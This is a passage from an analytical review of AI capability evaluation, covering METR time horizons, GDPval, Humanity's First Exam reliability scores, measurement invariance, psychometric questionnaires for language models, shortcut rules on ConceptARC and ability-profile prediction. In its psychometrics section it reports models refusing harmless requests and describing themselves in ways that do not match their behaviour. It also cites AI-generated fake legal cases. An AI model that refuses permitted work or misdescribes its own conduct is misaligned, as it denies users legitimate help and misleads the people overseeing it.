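Neither method produces z-scores, so neither yields a jaggedness index. METR reduces the human attempts at a task to one typical time, and GDPval normally has one human product per task and doesn't measure how much professionals differ. If several professionals did each GDPval task, researchers could estimate what share of them a model outperforms.

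For an employer, the value of a model's work depends on time as well as quality. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result and would have to redo the task whenever the model's work was worse. Because GPT-5's win rate was 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Even a model that always won would make it only about 3.6 times faster, unless reviewing also became quicker.

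### Missing context and the choice of tasks

Critics can object that both benchmarks give complete instructions, which real jobs rarely do. METR's tasks are also scored automatically, involve no other people and seldom penalize a single mistake. METR accepts this and compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks for "messiness", such as changing conditions or unclear feedback. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them as on cleaner ones. This is better evidence for the trend than for any particular time horizon, though even the messier tasks came from the same benchmark.

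GDPval's tasks are closer to office work, but the prompts supply context an employee would have to find. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what was missing. The paper describes the benchmark as a limited first version, and OpenAI plans more interactive tests.

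METR's and GDPval's human baselines also differ in how familiar the workers are with the tasks. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, which makes them slower and so lengthens the models' time horizons. GDPval's professionals based the tasks on their own work, so they may have known things that the prompt left out, which would favour the human product.

### Work is not an ability

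A long software task can require knowledge, planning, memory and persistence at once, so neither time horizon nor GDPval win rate isolates a cognitive ability. When Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1, they attributed 16 to abandoning the task too soon and seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic. A model that learned to keep going could therefore gain a longer time horizon without reasoning any better. Similarly, telling GPT-5 to check its formatting and other details raised its GDPval win rate by five percentage points. A cognitive profile might explain such results, but it might not predict whether a system is suited to a job.

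A long time horizon is limited evidence of general capability because it shows, mainly in software, that a model can complete tasks with many dependent steps. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and notes that its benchmarks mostly omit the key skills of management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. GDPval covers far more occupations, including nursing, but only the tasks that produce a digital file. A high win rate on nursing tasks would show that a model can write a good clinical document from the material supplied, but not that it could notice a patient getting worse.

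## Repeated trials in Humanity's First Exam

METR's main measure gives a model credit for tasks it completes half the time, which is too unreliable for work that nobody will check. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that tests whether models get easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure what a model can do at least once (its ceiling) and hide what it does consistently (its floor). Co-author Ryan Burnell also led the work on Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, which lists variation between repeated tries as a source of uncertainty in a system's percentile.

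### Families of four prompts

The benchmark has 544 prompts in 20 subcategories, such as object counting, simple arithmetic and following strict formatting instructions. Of the prompts, 228 contain only text and 316 also include an image. One image shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs "in the forefront" that have no steam rising from them. The model answers in a single turn without tools, so the harness should matter much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

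The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

Kelly and colleagues chose which skills to test by starting with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial prompts, sorted the prompts into 23 narrow abilities and wrote new seed prompts for each ability. Three of the abilities, including analogical reasoning, have no prompts in the final benchmark.

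Every seed had to pass three filters. Simplicity meant that the task and the model's failure were easy to explain. Relatability meant that people could easily solve the task with common sense or perception, without expertise. Shock value meant that a failure looked absurd in a model that could do much harder things. Each seed also had to test a single ability, and at least one of five leading models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

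### The strict measure

Kelly and colleagues use pass@1 to measure the share of prompts that a model gets right on one try. Family pass@4 measures the ceiling, which is whether the model can solve a family's task at least once in four tries. Family pass⁴ measures the floor by requiring correct answers to all four related prompts on all four tries, so a single wrong answer in sixteen means failure. The Family Reliability Gap is the difference between family pass@4 and family pass⁴.

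Humanity's First Exam tested 18 models, including the leading models and faster, cheaper ones. The top five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴. Their family pass⁴ scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Across all 18 models, the Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The lenient measure, family pass@4, barely separates good models from poor ones. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the strict measure, family pass⁴, ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. But the strict measure makes small differences look large. The best model makes at least one mistake in sixteen answers nearly 8% of the time, which Faisal describes as failing nearly 8% of the time. On a single try, the top five models fail only 2% to 4% of the time.

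Rojas reports that the researchers calculated confidence intervals by drawing families at random 10,000 times and recalculating the score for each draw. They drew whole families because four similar prompts give less information than four unrelated ones. With 136 families, a score of about 86% has a margin of error of roughly six points. The gap between 80.5% and 92.4% is probably real, but models two or three points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on a new set of questions.

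### Whether errors cluster

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time and sixteen in a row right 61.4% of the time. Family pass⁴ requires sixteen correct answers, and the observed average of 85.8% is far higher than independent errors would produce. Many of the errors must therefore occur on the same prompts or families.

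The next table shows how often all sixteen answers would be right under four assumed patterns of error. A "coin-toss prompt" is one that the model answers correctly on half of its tries.

| Pattern of errors | 96% accuracy on one try | 97% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on every try | 52.0% | 61.4% | 72.4% |
| Coin-toss prompts scattered among families, no other errors | 73.2% | 79.3% | 85.8% |
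| The same scattered prompts always fail | 84.9% | 88.5% | 92.2% |
| The same whole families always fail | 96.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

At the top five models' accuracies, independent errors would produce strict scores of at most 72.4%, but the lowest of the five scores is 80.5%. Families that always fail can't explain the results either, because each of the five models reached 100% on family pass@4. The observed average strict score is what a model with 98% accuracy would get if its errors came from prompts that fail half the time and are scattered across families. At 97% accuracy, the unreliable prompts would have to fail more than half the time or tend to occur in the same families.

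The number of errors per failed set shows the same clustering. At 97% accuracy, a set of sixteen answers contains 0.48 errors on average. If only 14.2% of sets contain any error, those sets must average about 3.4 errors each. If errors were independent, 38.6% of sets would contain at least one, and those sets would average about 1.2 errors each.

Clustering affects how much a user can gain by asking again. If a model gets a prompt right on 75% of independent tries, a majority of five tries will be right about 90% of the time. If it gets the prompt right on only 25% of tries, a majority will be right about 10% of the time, so asking again will mostly produce more wrong answers.

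Whether errors are independent or clustered also affects longer jobs. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if errors accumulate. With independent errors and 97% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half at 23 steps. With clustered errors, a model could complete much longer jobs that avoid its weak spots, but would often fail short ones that include them. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers systems that carry out whole tasks, also shows a substantial gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly overall and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

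A capability profile based on single tries can hide differences that matter in use. A model with 99% accuracy on one ability and 95% on another looks almost equally good at both, but if its errors are independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right 85% of the time on the first and 44% on the second. Whether these differences would change the jaggedness index depends on how consistent people are at the same tasks.

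### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas, models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted distinct objects in 23%. The share of visual errors is high partly because 58% of the prompts include an image. But even if all the other wrong answers came from text-only prompts, errors would still be about twice as common on prompts with images.

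More reasoning before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, probably because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from a false description of it. Going through a word letter by letter can correct a hasty answer about spelling, but if a model detects only five of the six mugs in a picture, more reasoning can't reveal the sixth. This fits the gap that Khoja and Hiscott reported between performance on matrix puzzles in words and in pictures.

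### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues used five models to select the seeds: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In May and June 2026, they dropped any candidate that all five answered correctly on all four tries. This keeps the benchmark from filling up with questions that no longer distinguish between models, but the scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. If the five models had answered 950 of 1,000 easy questions perfectly, only the other 50 could have become seeds.

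*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the test of expert knowledge that inspired the new benchmark's name, similarly rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Models' low scores at launch partly follow from this rule, just as the human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 follows from keeping only tasks that people had solved.

The rule in Humanity's First Exam is less severe than it may sound, because five models with four tries each have twenty chances to make a mistake. If every model had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, at least one of the twenty answers would be wrong 46% of the time. At 99%, this would still happen 18% of the time. Some seeds are therefore probably questions on which one model was unlucky once, rather than persistent weak spots.

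Such questions make later results look better. A model that failed a seed by bad luck in May would probably pass it in November without having improved. Models outside the selection panel also have an advantage. Suppose two equally able models each fail a different 3% of easy questions. If only one is on the panel, the benchmark will include its weak spots but not the other's. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made "significant progress" on the benchmark over six months. Much of that progress may be real, but GPT-5.5 was on the panel and GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't, so comparing them probably exaggerates the improvement.

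Google is also running a contest until 15 December 2026, offering $50,000 of Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that models still get wrong. Rojas expects the winning entries to influence future versions of the exam. If new failures keep replacing questions that models have mastered, scores could stay at around 86% while models become more reliable. Measuring progress would then require a fixed set of questions alongside the updated one.

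The benchmark is also a weak basis for a detailed profile because it covers abilities unevenly. Thirteen families test constraint satisfaction (following strict instructions, such as a ban on a certain word), but only two test causal reasoning. Constraint satisfaction therefore counts more than six times as much as causal reasoning in the overall score, and a score for causal reasoning alone would depend on eight prompts.

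### How easy the questions are for people

Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that most people can complete. They selected the tasks by judgement, using the relatability filter, rather than by measuring how often people succeed. The paper also discusses how models' errors compare with how difficult people find the tasks, but its headline results include no human score on family pass⁴, so they give no number of human tries to compare with the models' four.

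A human score matters here because the strict measure penalizes even rare slips. Someone who answered 99% of the prompts correctly, with independent errors, would get all sixteen answers right 85.1% of the time, about the same as the average of the top five models. At 99.5%, the figure would be 92.3%, about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. People make mistakes even on very simple tasks. In the data of Hou and colleagues, they failed to reverse 4% of three-digit lists.

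The results are good evidence that leading models sometimes fail at tasks that look trivial, but they don't show that people are more consistent. People might do better than these calculations suggest, since their errors may cluster too. They might also disagree with the official answers to some prompts, such as the one about the mugs, where it may be unclear which mugs count as in the forefront.

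ReliabilityBench, one of the datasets used to calibrate the ADeLe scales, contains both kinds of evidence. According to Romero and colleagues, its creators asked people how difficult the questions were and also recorded how often people answered them correctly. The subjects included simple arithmetic, anagrams and geography. Researchers can use the two measures to check whether people usually get the questions they consider easy right.

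Repeating the models' test with people would be harder. Four tries at all 544 prompts means 2,176 answers, or about 12 hours at 20 seconds each. People would also remember their earlier answers, while a model can start each try afresh. A more practical test would have people and models answer each prompt once, and compare how often they get all four prompts in a family right. Google DeepMind keeps 432 prompts private but has published the other 112, which one person could answer in under 40 minutes.

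## Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

Giving people and models the same prompts under the same rules would make the comparison in Humanity's First Exam fairer, but equal scores still wouldn't prove equal ability. A pupil who has seen the answer sheet and one who hasn't can both get 90%. Equal scores indicate equal ability only if the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Anyone who uses a z-score or percentile to measure a system's ability assumes that this condition holds.

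### What must be equal across groups

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the condition with a linear model. If ξ is a test-taker's level of some trait, the score X on item i is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

The intercept α is the expected score when the trait is zero, the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait, and ε is random error. Measurement invariance holds if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, F, whichever group they belong to:

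F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

The intercepts, the loadings and the distribution of the errors must therefore all match. Researchers also test for weaker forms of equivalence, in which only some of these match. If only the loadings match, they can compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group, but they can't compare the groups' averages, because a higher intercept in one group raises that group's scores at every level of the trait. The claim that a model is at the 80th human percentile in reasoning compares levels of the trait, so it requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings.

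In an item response model, difficulty acts as the intercept. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for people, so a person of ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Suppose also that a model of ability 0 was trained on many similar items, which makes this one two units easier for it. The model's chance of success is then 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, the same as for a person of ability 2. An evaluator who uses the human difficulty will therefore estimate the model's ability as 2. If human abilities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this error moves the model from the 50th percentile to about the 98th.

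If only half of the items on such a test are two units easier for the model, it will average 69% and appear to have an ability of 0.8. The evaluator can notice this because the model does better on some items than its overall score predicts. But if every item is two units easier, no analysis of the model's answers can distinguish it from a person of ability 2. The evaluator then needs outside evidence, such as results on new questions that can't have been in the training data.

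Training exposure can also make a flat profile look jagged. If a model has ability 0 in both history and spatial reasoning, but training exposure makes every history question two units easier for it, its z-scores will be about 2 and 0. Its jaggedness index will be 1 instead of 0.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits, and to design tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and calibrate items on a particular human population, so the items may work differently for a model. The trait may also have no counterpart in a machine. They argue that a score on a human test is poor evidence of a model's intelligence or personality until someone has validated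 the test for models, though they don't claim to prove that models lack either.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-statement personality questionnaire 100 times. One statement, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, it had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and at most 0.22 on the other four traits. For GPT-4, its loading on open-mindedness was only 0.25, about the same as its 0.24 on neuroticism. Squaring the loading gives the share of variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

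This analysis treats 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable. The runs differ only through randomness in how the model generates text, whereas people differ in lasting ways. One person who answered the questionnaire 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. The result is good evidence that the human scoring model doesn't describe GPT-4's variation between runs, but weaker evidence about differences between models.

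The criticism of average scores is more persuasive. Human averages on the five personality traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. If half of the statements are reverse-scored, a program that answers "agree a little" (4 points) to everything will average 3, because each reversed 4 counts as 2, and would seem to have an ordinary human personality. A study that looks only for human-like averages therefore has little chance of disproving its hypothesis.

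### Attitudes, personality and behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether models' test scores match their behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a related task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

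The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), as people do. For most models, rewording the statements changed the answers no more than it did for a sample of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more of the models' answers, though it has little effect on people. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer before and after the reversal on only 19% of the sexism items.

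The correlations between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour on tasks were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism the models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for qualities such as a "warm and generous spirit". Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger a model's guardrails, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one kind of task for each topic, so other tasks might give different correlations.

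The mismatch could have arisen because the questionnaires were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five stable factors. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five factors.

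The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). For caution, the correlation was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious (0.63). Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its confidence interval also included zero. Because the questionnaire was designed for models, these poor results are probably due at least partly to relying on self-description.

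Both studies concern attitudes and personality, not abilities. A model can describe itself as fair without being fair, but its score on an ability test depends on whether its answers are correct. The studies are therefore no reason to dismiss ability scores. They do show that a test can give consistent results and correlate with related tests without measuring what its name suggests.

### A general factor across models

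Researchers have looked at whether AI models' scores on ability tests have the same structure as people's scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The researchers found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks and three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the factors explained 82% of the variation. But the statistical model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90, and 29 language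 models are too few to settle the number of factors.

Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor and a smaller one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge, which Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats as a separate ability. Later analyses found a stronger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. If five human tests all correlated at 0.475, the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.475) / 5, or 58%, of the variation.

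These results suggest that models' abilities rise and fall together at least as much as people's do, but the cause may be different. In a sample of children aged 5 to 18, scores on almost any two tests would correlate strongly because older children do better on both. Size could have the same effect among language models. Kearns (2026) argues in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that the abilities extracted by factor analysis are often proxies for model size. When Kearns allowed size to influence abilities in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved.

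The 2023 data allow a rough check. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51 across the 29 models, while the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. The correlation with size held constant is:

(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.51²)] = 0.25

Size accounts for about half of the relationship. The same formula reduces the correlation between comprehension and language modelling from 0.43 to 0.14. The sample is small, so these figures are imprecise, but they support Kearns's argument.

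Finding a general factor in both people and models also doesn't establish measurement invariance, which requires each test to have the same loading in both groups. Researchers disagree about what some benchmarks measure. HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Ilić and Gignac classify it as a test of fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge. In the latter's analysis, it loaded on comprehension (0.88) and hardly at all on reasoning (−0.04). A profile could therefore list the same result under reasoning, knowledge or language.

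Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor represents intelligence or achievement (expertise a system has acquired through training). The answer depends on how models reach their answers, which correlations between total scores cannot show.

### Shortcuts behind correct answers

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules that people and models gave for their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, each based on a concept such as "inside and outside". Both people and models had to produce the final grid and state the rule in words. People saw the grids as coloured pictures, while models in the main comparison received them as numbers, with a digit for each colour.

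OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles using programming tools, and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number. This gave the right answer, but the method could fail if the colours were renumbered. People couldn't have used this shortcut because they never saw the numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use it if the numbers were shown.

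The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were shortcuts, shortcuts would account for 26% of people's correct answers, almost the same share as for o3. Of all the puzzles, o3 solved at most 55% with the intended rule, while people solved between 54% and 68%. The human figure is probably well above 54%, since an unclear description does not usually indicate a shortcut.

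With pictures, accuracy instead understated what the models had worked out. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. A model may therefore score low on a visual reasoning test because it has trouble reading or reproducing the grid, even when it has found the rule.

Those models date from 2025. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a lucky shortcut was less likely to solve every grid. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors were independent and every grid equally hard, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The model had probably found a dependable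 rule for many of those 23%, and rules that worked only sometimes for many others. The results include no human baseline, so they don't show whether people would be more consistent.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the model's internal representations of the puzzles. In up to 73.4% of comparisons, the representations of two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, were more alike than those of two puzzles that required different operations. Chance would give 50%. When puzzles were compared by ConceptARC concept instead, the figure at the same layer was 64.5%. The model seems to group puzzles more by the operation they require than by their ConceptARC concept. This is evidence that it learns more than superficial patterns, although the researchers haven't shown that it uses these groupings to solve puzzles.

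Their experiment with a small network, trained from scratch on the puzzles' examples, shows that a high score can come from practice, although the puzzles are meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The network solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when trained on 24. That was more than any of the large models, which had seen three examples per puzzle. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model has practised can't easily tell whether its score reflects reasoning or practice.

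### Whether people and machines find the same items hard

Under the simplest item response model, measurement invariance implies that the items hardest for people should also be hardest for machines. This did not hold in the digit task of Hou and colleagues, where models did better than people at repeating long lists but worse at reversing short ones. If success rates P are converted to the item response scale with ln(P / (1 − P)), repeating nine digits is about 3.9 units harder than reversing three for people, but 0.7 units easier for models. This relative shift of more than four units is over twice the shift in the training example.

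*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ReliabilityBench, found that questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for models too. But the models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem therefore can't assume that it will get the easy ones right.

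This is compatible with Erdil's claim that how hard a task is for people correlates weakly at best with how hard it is for AI. Longer addition problems give both people and models more chances to make mistakes, as do longer versions of other tasks. But there is less reason to expect different kinds of task to fall in the same order of difficulty for both. Even within METR's mostly technical tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found a wide range of task lengths over which tasks that took people longer were almost no harder for AI.

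A high correlation between item difficulties for people and for models would not be enough to make their scores comparable. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and both sets of difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 units. Predictions of the models' difficulties from the human ones would still have a typical error of 2 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 1.2 units, which is enough to turn an expected success rate of 50% into 77% or 23%. These errors partly cancel out over a long and varied test, but they matter for a dimension that depends on a few items. The correlation would also stay at 0.8 if every item became two units easier for the models.

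### Achievement without human methods

Developers can reply that a capability claim is about what a system achieves, not how it does so. A calculator's answers are useful even though it doesn't divide the way a schoolchild does. Google DeepMind's framework also defines abilities without reference to mechanism. Beger and colleagues agree that methods unlike ours are sometimes desirable, for example when AI looks for new patterns in protein sequences.

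This reply holds when the test is the work itself or a fair sample of it. If a model reliably produces good spreadsheets of the kind an employer needs, the employer doesn't have to know whether it has human-like quantitative reasoning. GDPval and METR's tasks are closer to this case than a matrix puzzle is, although both leave out much of the context of real jobs. The reply also holds for some comparisons between models. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably when the models have been trained on the same data, even if nobody knows what trait the benchmark measures.

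A machine's score on a human test is much weaker evidence when the conclusion extends beyond the tasks on the test. A person's exam result is informative partly because the skills it tests usually come with others that it doesn't. Someone who passes the bar exam presumably knows not to invent a precedent. GPT-4 passed the exam too, but Sühr and colleagues point out that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases generated by AI. GPT-4 did well on the exam's questions, but it would be a mistake to infer the rest of a lawyer's competence from that result, as one might for a person.

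The reply also doesn't justify comparisons between dimensions. If training exposure has made the history questions easier for a model but not the spatial ones, the model does achieve more on the history test, but that doesn't show that its ability in history is greater or that its profile is jagged. The reply doesn't help when people need to follow a system's reasoning either. Beger and colleagues argue that a system must grasp the concepts people use in order to explain its reasoning in terms they can understand.

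How a system reaches its answers also affects how well it performs when conditions change. Claude Sonnet 4's rule about colour numbers worked as well as the intended one until someone changed the numbering. Without examining a model's internals, an evaluator can look for such weaknesses by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score falls. In preliminary experiments, Beger and colleagues also found signs that models are overfitted to the standard colour numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

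## Whether a profile predicts performance on new tasks

Another way to test a score is to use it to predict how a model will do on tasks that weren't used to produce the score. A profile can pass this test even if the model doesn't reach its answers the way a human would. Zhou and colleagues ran this test with the ADeLe scales. A later study extends their method to the workplace but doesn't compare its predictions with how AI systems perform there.

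### Forecasting single answers

Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models and the rated items in ADeLe, which cover 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. The models ranged from OpenAI's Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the items correctly, to o1, which answered 84%. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts items by yes-or-no questions such as whether an item demands more than level 3 in logic. The forest received 19 ratings per item (18 for demands and one for how hard the answer is to guess) and learned which combinations of ratings marked the items the model tended to get right. It then estimated the model's chance of success on items that were not in the forest's training data.

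Zhou and colleagues compared profile-based prediction with two predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a random forest that received a numerical summary of the words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict the successes of the model under study. The simplest alternative is to use the average accuracy of the model under study as its predicted chance of success on every item.

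The predictors were scored on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination was measured by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 70% of items, a predictor that assigns a 70% chance of success to every item is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of only 0.5, because it doesn't separate easy items from hard ones.

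The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. More accurate models count for more in the averages.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

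On familiar tasks, the demand ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned Llama, although training took four seconds per model with the ratings and 300 hours with Llama. On new benchmarks, the summary of the words did slightly worse than chance, while the demand ratings put about three in four pairs in the right order and beat the fine-tuned Llama for all 15 models.

On new benchmarks, that lead averaged 0.08 for the nine models without built-in reasoning and 0.02 for the six that reason at length before answering. For o1, it was only 0.006 (0.710 against 0.704), although the demand ratings were still much better calibrated, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 9.5. Most newer models also reason at length, so the average in the table probably overstates the ratings' advantage in distinguishing these models' successes from their failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller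 lead to a shortage of very hard items and of varied combinations of demands, and expect a broader collection to help.

The "new" benchmarks were also fairly similar to the old ones. All 20 consisted of text questions with answers that a program could check, and the researchers had excluded any on which models of GPT-4's standard scored 75% or more. Successfully predicting scores on a left-out benchmark of this kind is weaker evidence that a profile would predict performance on a week of office work.

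This result also falls short of showing that profiles predict performance. In the 2025 preprint's main experiment, the forest learned directly from the model's record on thousands of rated items and never received the model's ability profile. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the *Nature* version nevertheless credits the profile with predicting success on tasks that a model has never encountered. Zhou and colleagues say that an evaluator can also predict success by comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands, but they recommend a trained predictor over this method.

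The experiment shows that the demand ratings contain information about what makes an item hard for a given model, but not that the 18 scores measure 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as all 19 ratings. Some of the predictive power also comes from atypicality, volume and how easy an answer is to guess, none of which is an ability.

### A profile for the workplace

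*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, by Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, tries to tell employers which parts of a job suit a particular AI system. Three of its five authors also worked on ADeLe, and the paper uses a similar method with a different list of abilities.

The test battery has 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks, including tests of planning, navigation, medical knowledge and understanding other people's beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every item from 0 to 5 on how much it demanded of each of 18 abilities. Their ratings differed so much for attention and for remembering to do things later that Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities. They averaged the two models' ratings for the other 16.

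Many of those 16 abilities were hard to separate because items that required one usually required others too. Prunty and colleagues merged abilities with similar patterns of demand, which left eight dimensions. This practical grouping depends on which demands occur together in these benchmarks, so a different set of benchmarks could produce different groups even for the same AI systems.

To estimate a system's eight abilities, they used a Bayesian item response model. It starts with the same broad guess for every ability and revises it according to which items the system got right. The result for each ability is a range of plausible values, which is wider when the items say little about it. For each dimension an item requires, the model calculates a margin:

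margin = ability − demand

Both use a logarithmic scale, so each additional level of demand multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7. The model then has to combine the margins into one chance of success.

### How a weak ability limits a task

The obvious way to combine them is to average, so that a surplus in one ability makes up for a shortfall in another. Prunty and colleagues instead chose a rule that gives more influence to the weakest margin. If the constant that sets the overall success rate is zero, their rule is:

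P = 1 / (1 + average of exp(−margin))

As the margin rises from very negative to very positive, exp(−margin) falls from very large to almost zero. Suppose an item requires both language and planning. The next table compares the two rules.

| Language margin | Planning margin | Chance of success by averaging | Chance with the weak-ability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +3 | −3 | 50% | 9% |
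| +6 | −3 | 82% | 9% |
| +3 | −1 | 73% | 42% |

With averaging, better language ability raises the chance of success from 50% to 82%, even though the system still can't plan well enough. With the weak-ability rule, better language ability barely changes the chance of success, but improving the planning margin from −3 to −1 raises it from 9% to 42%.

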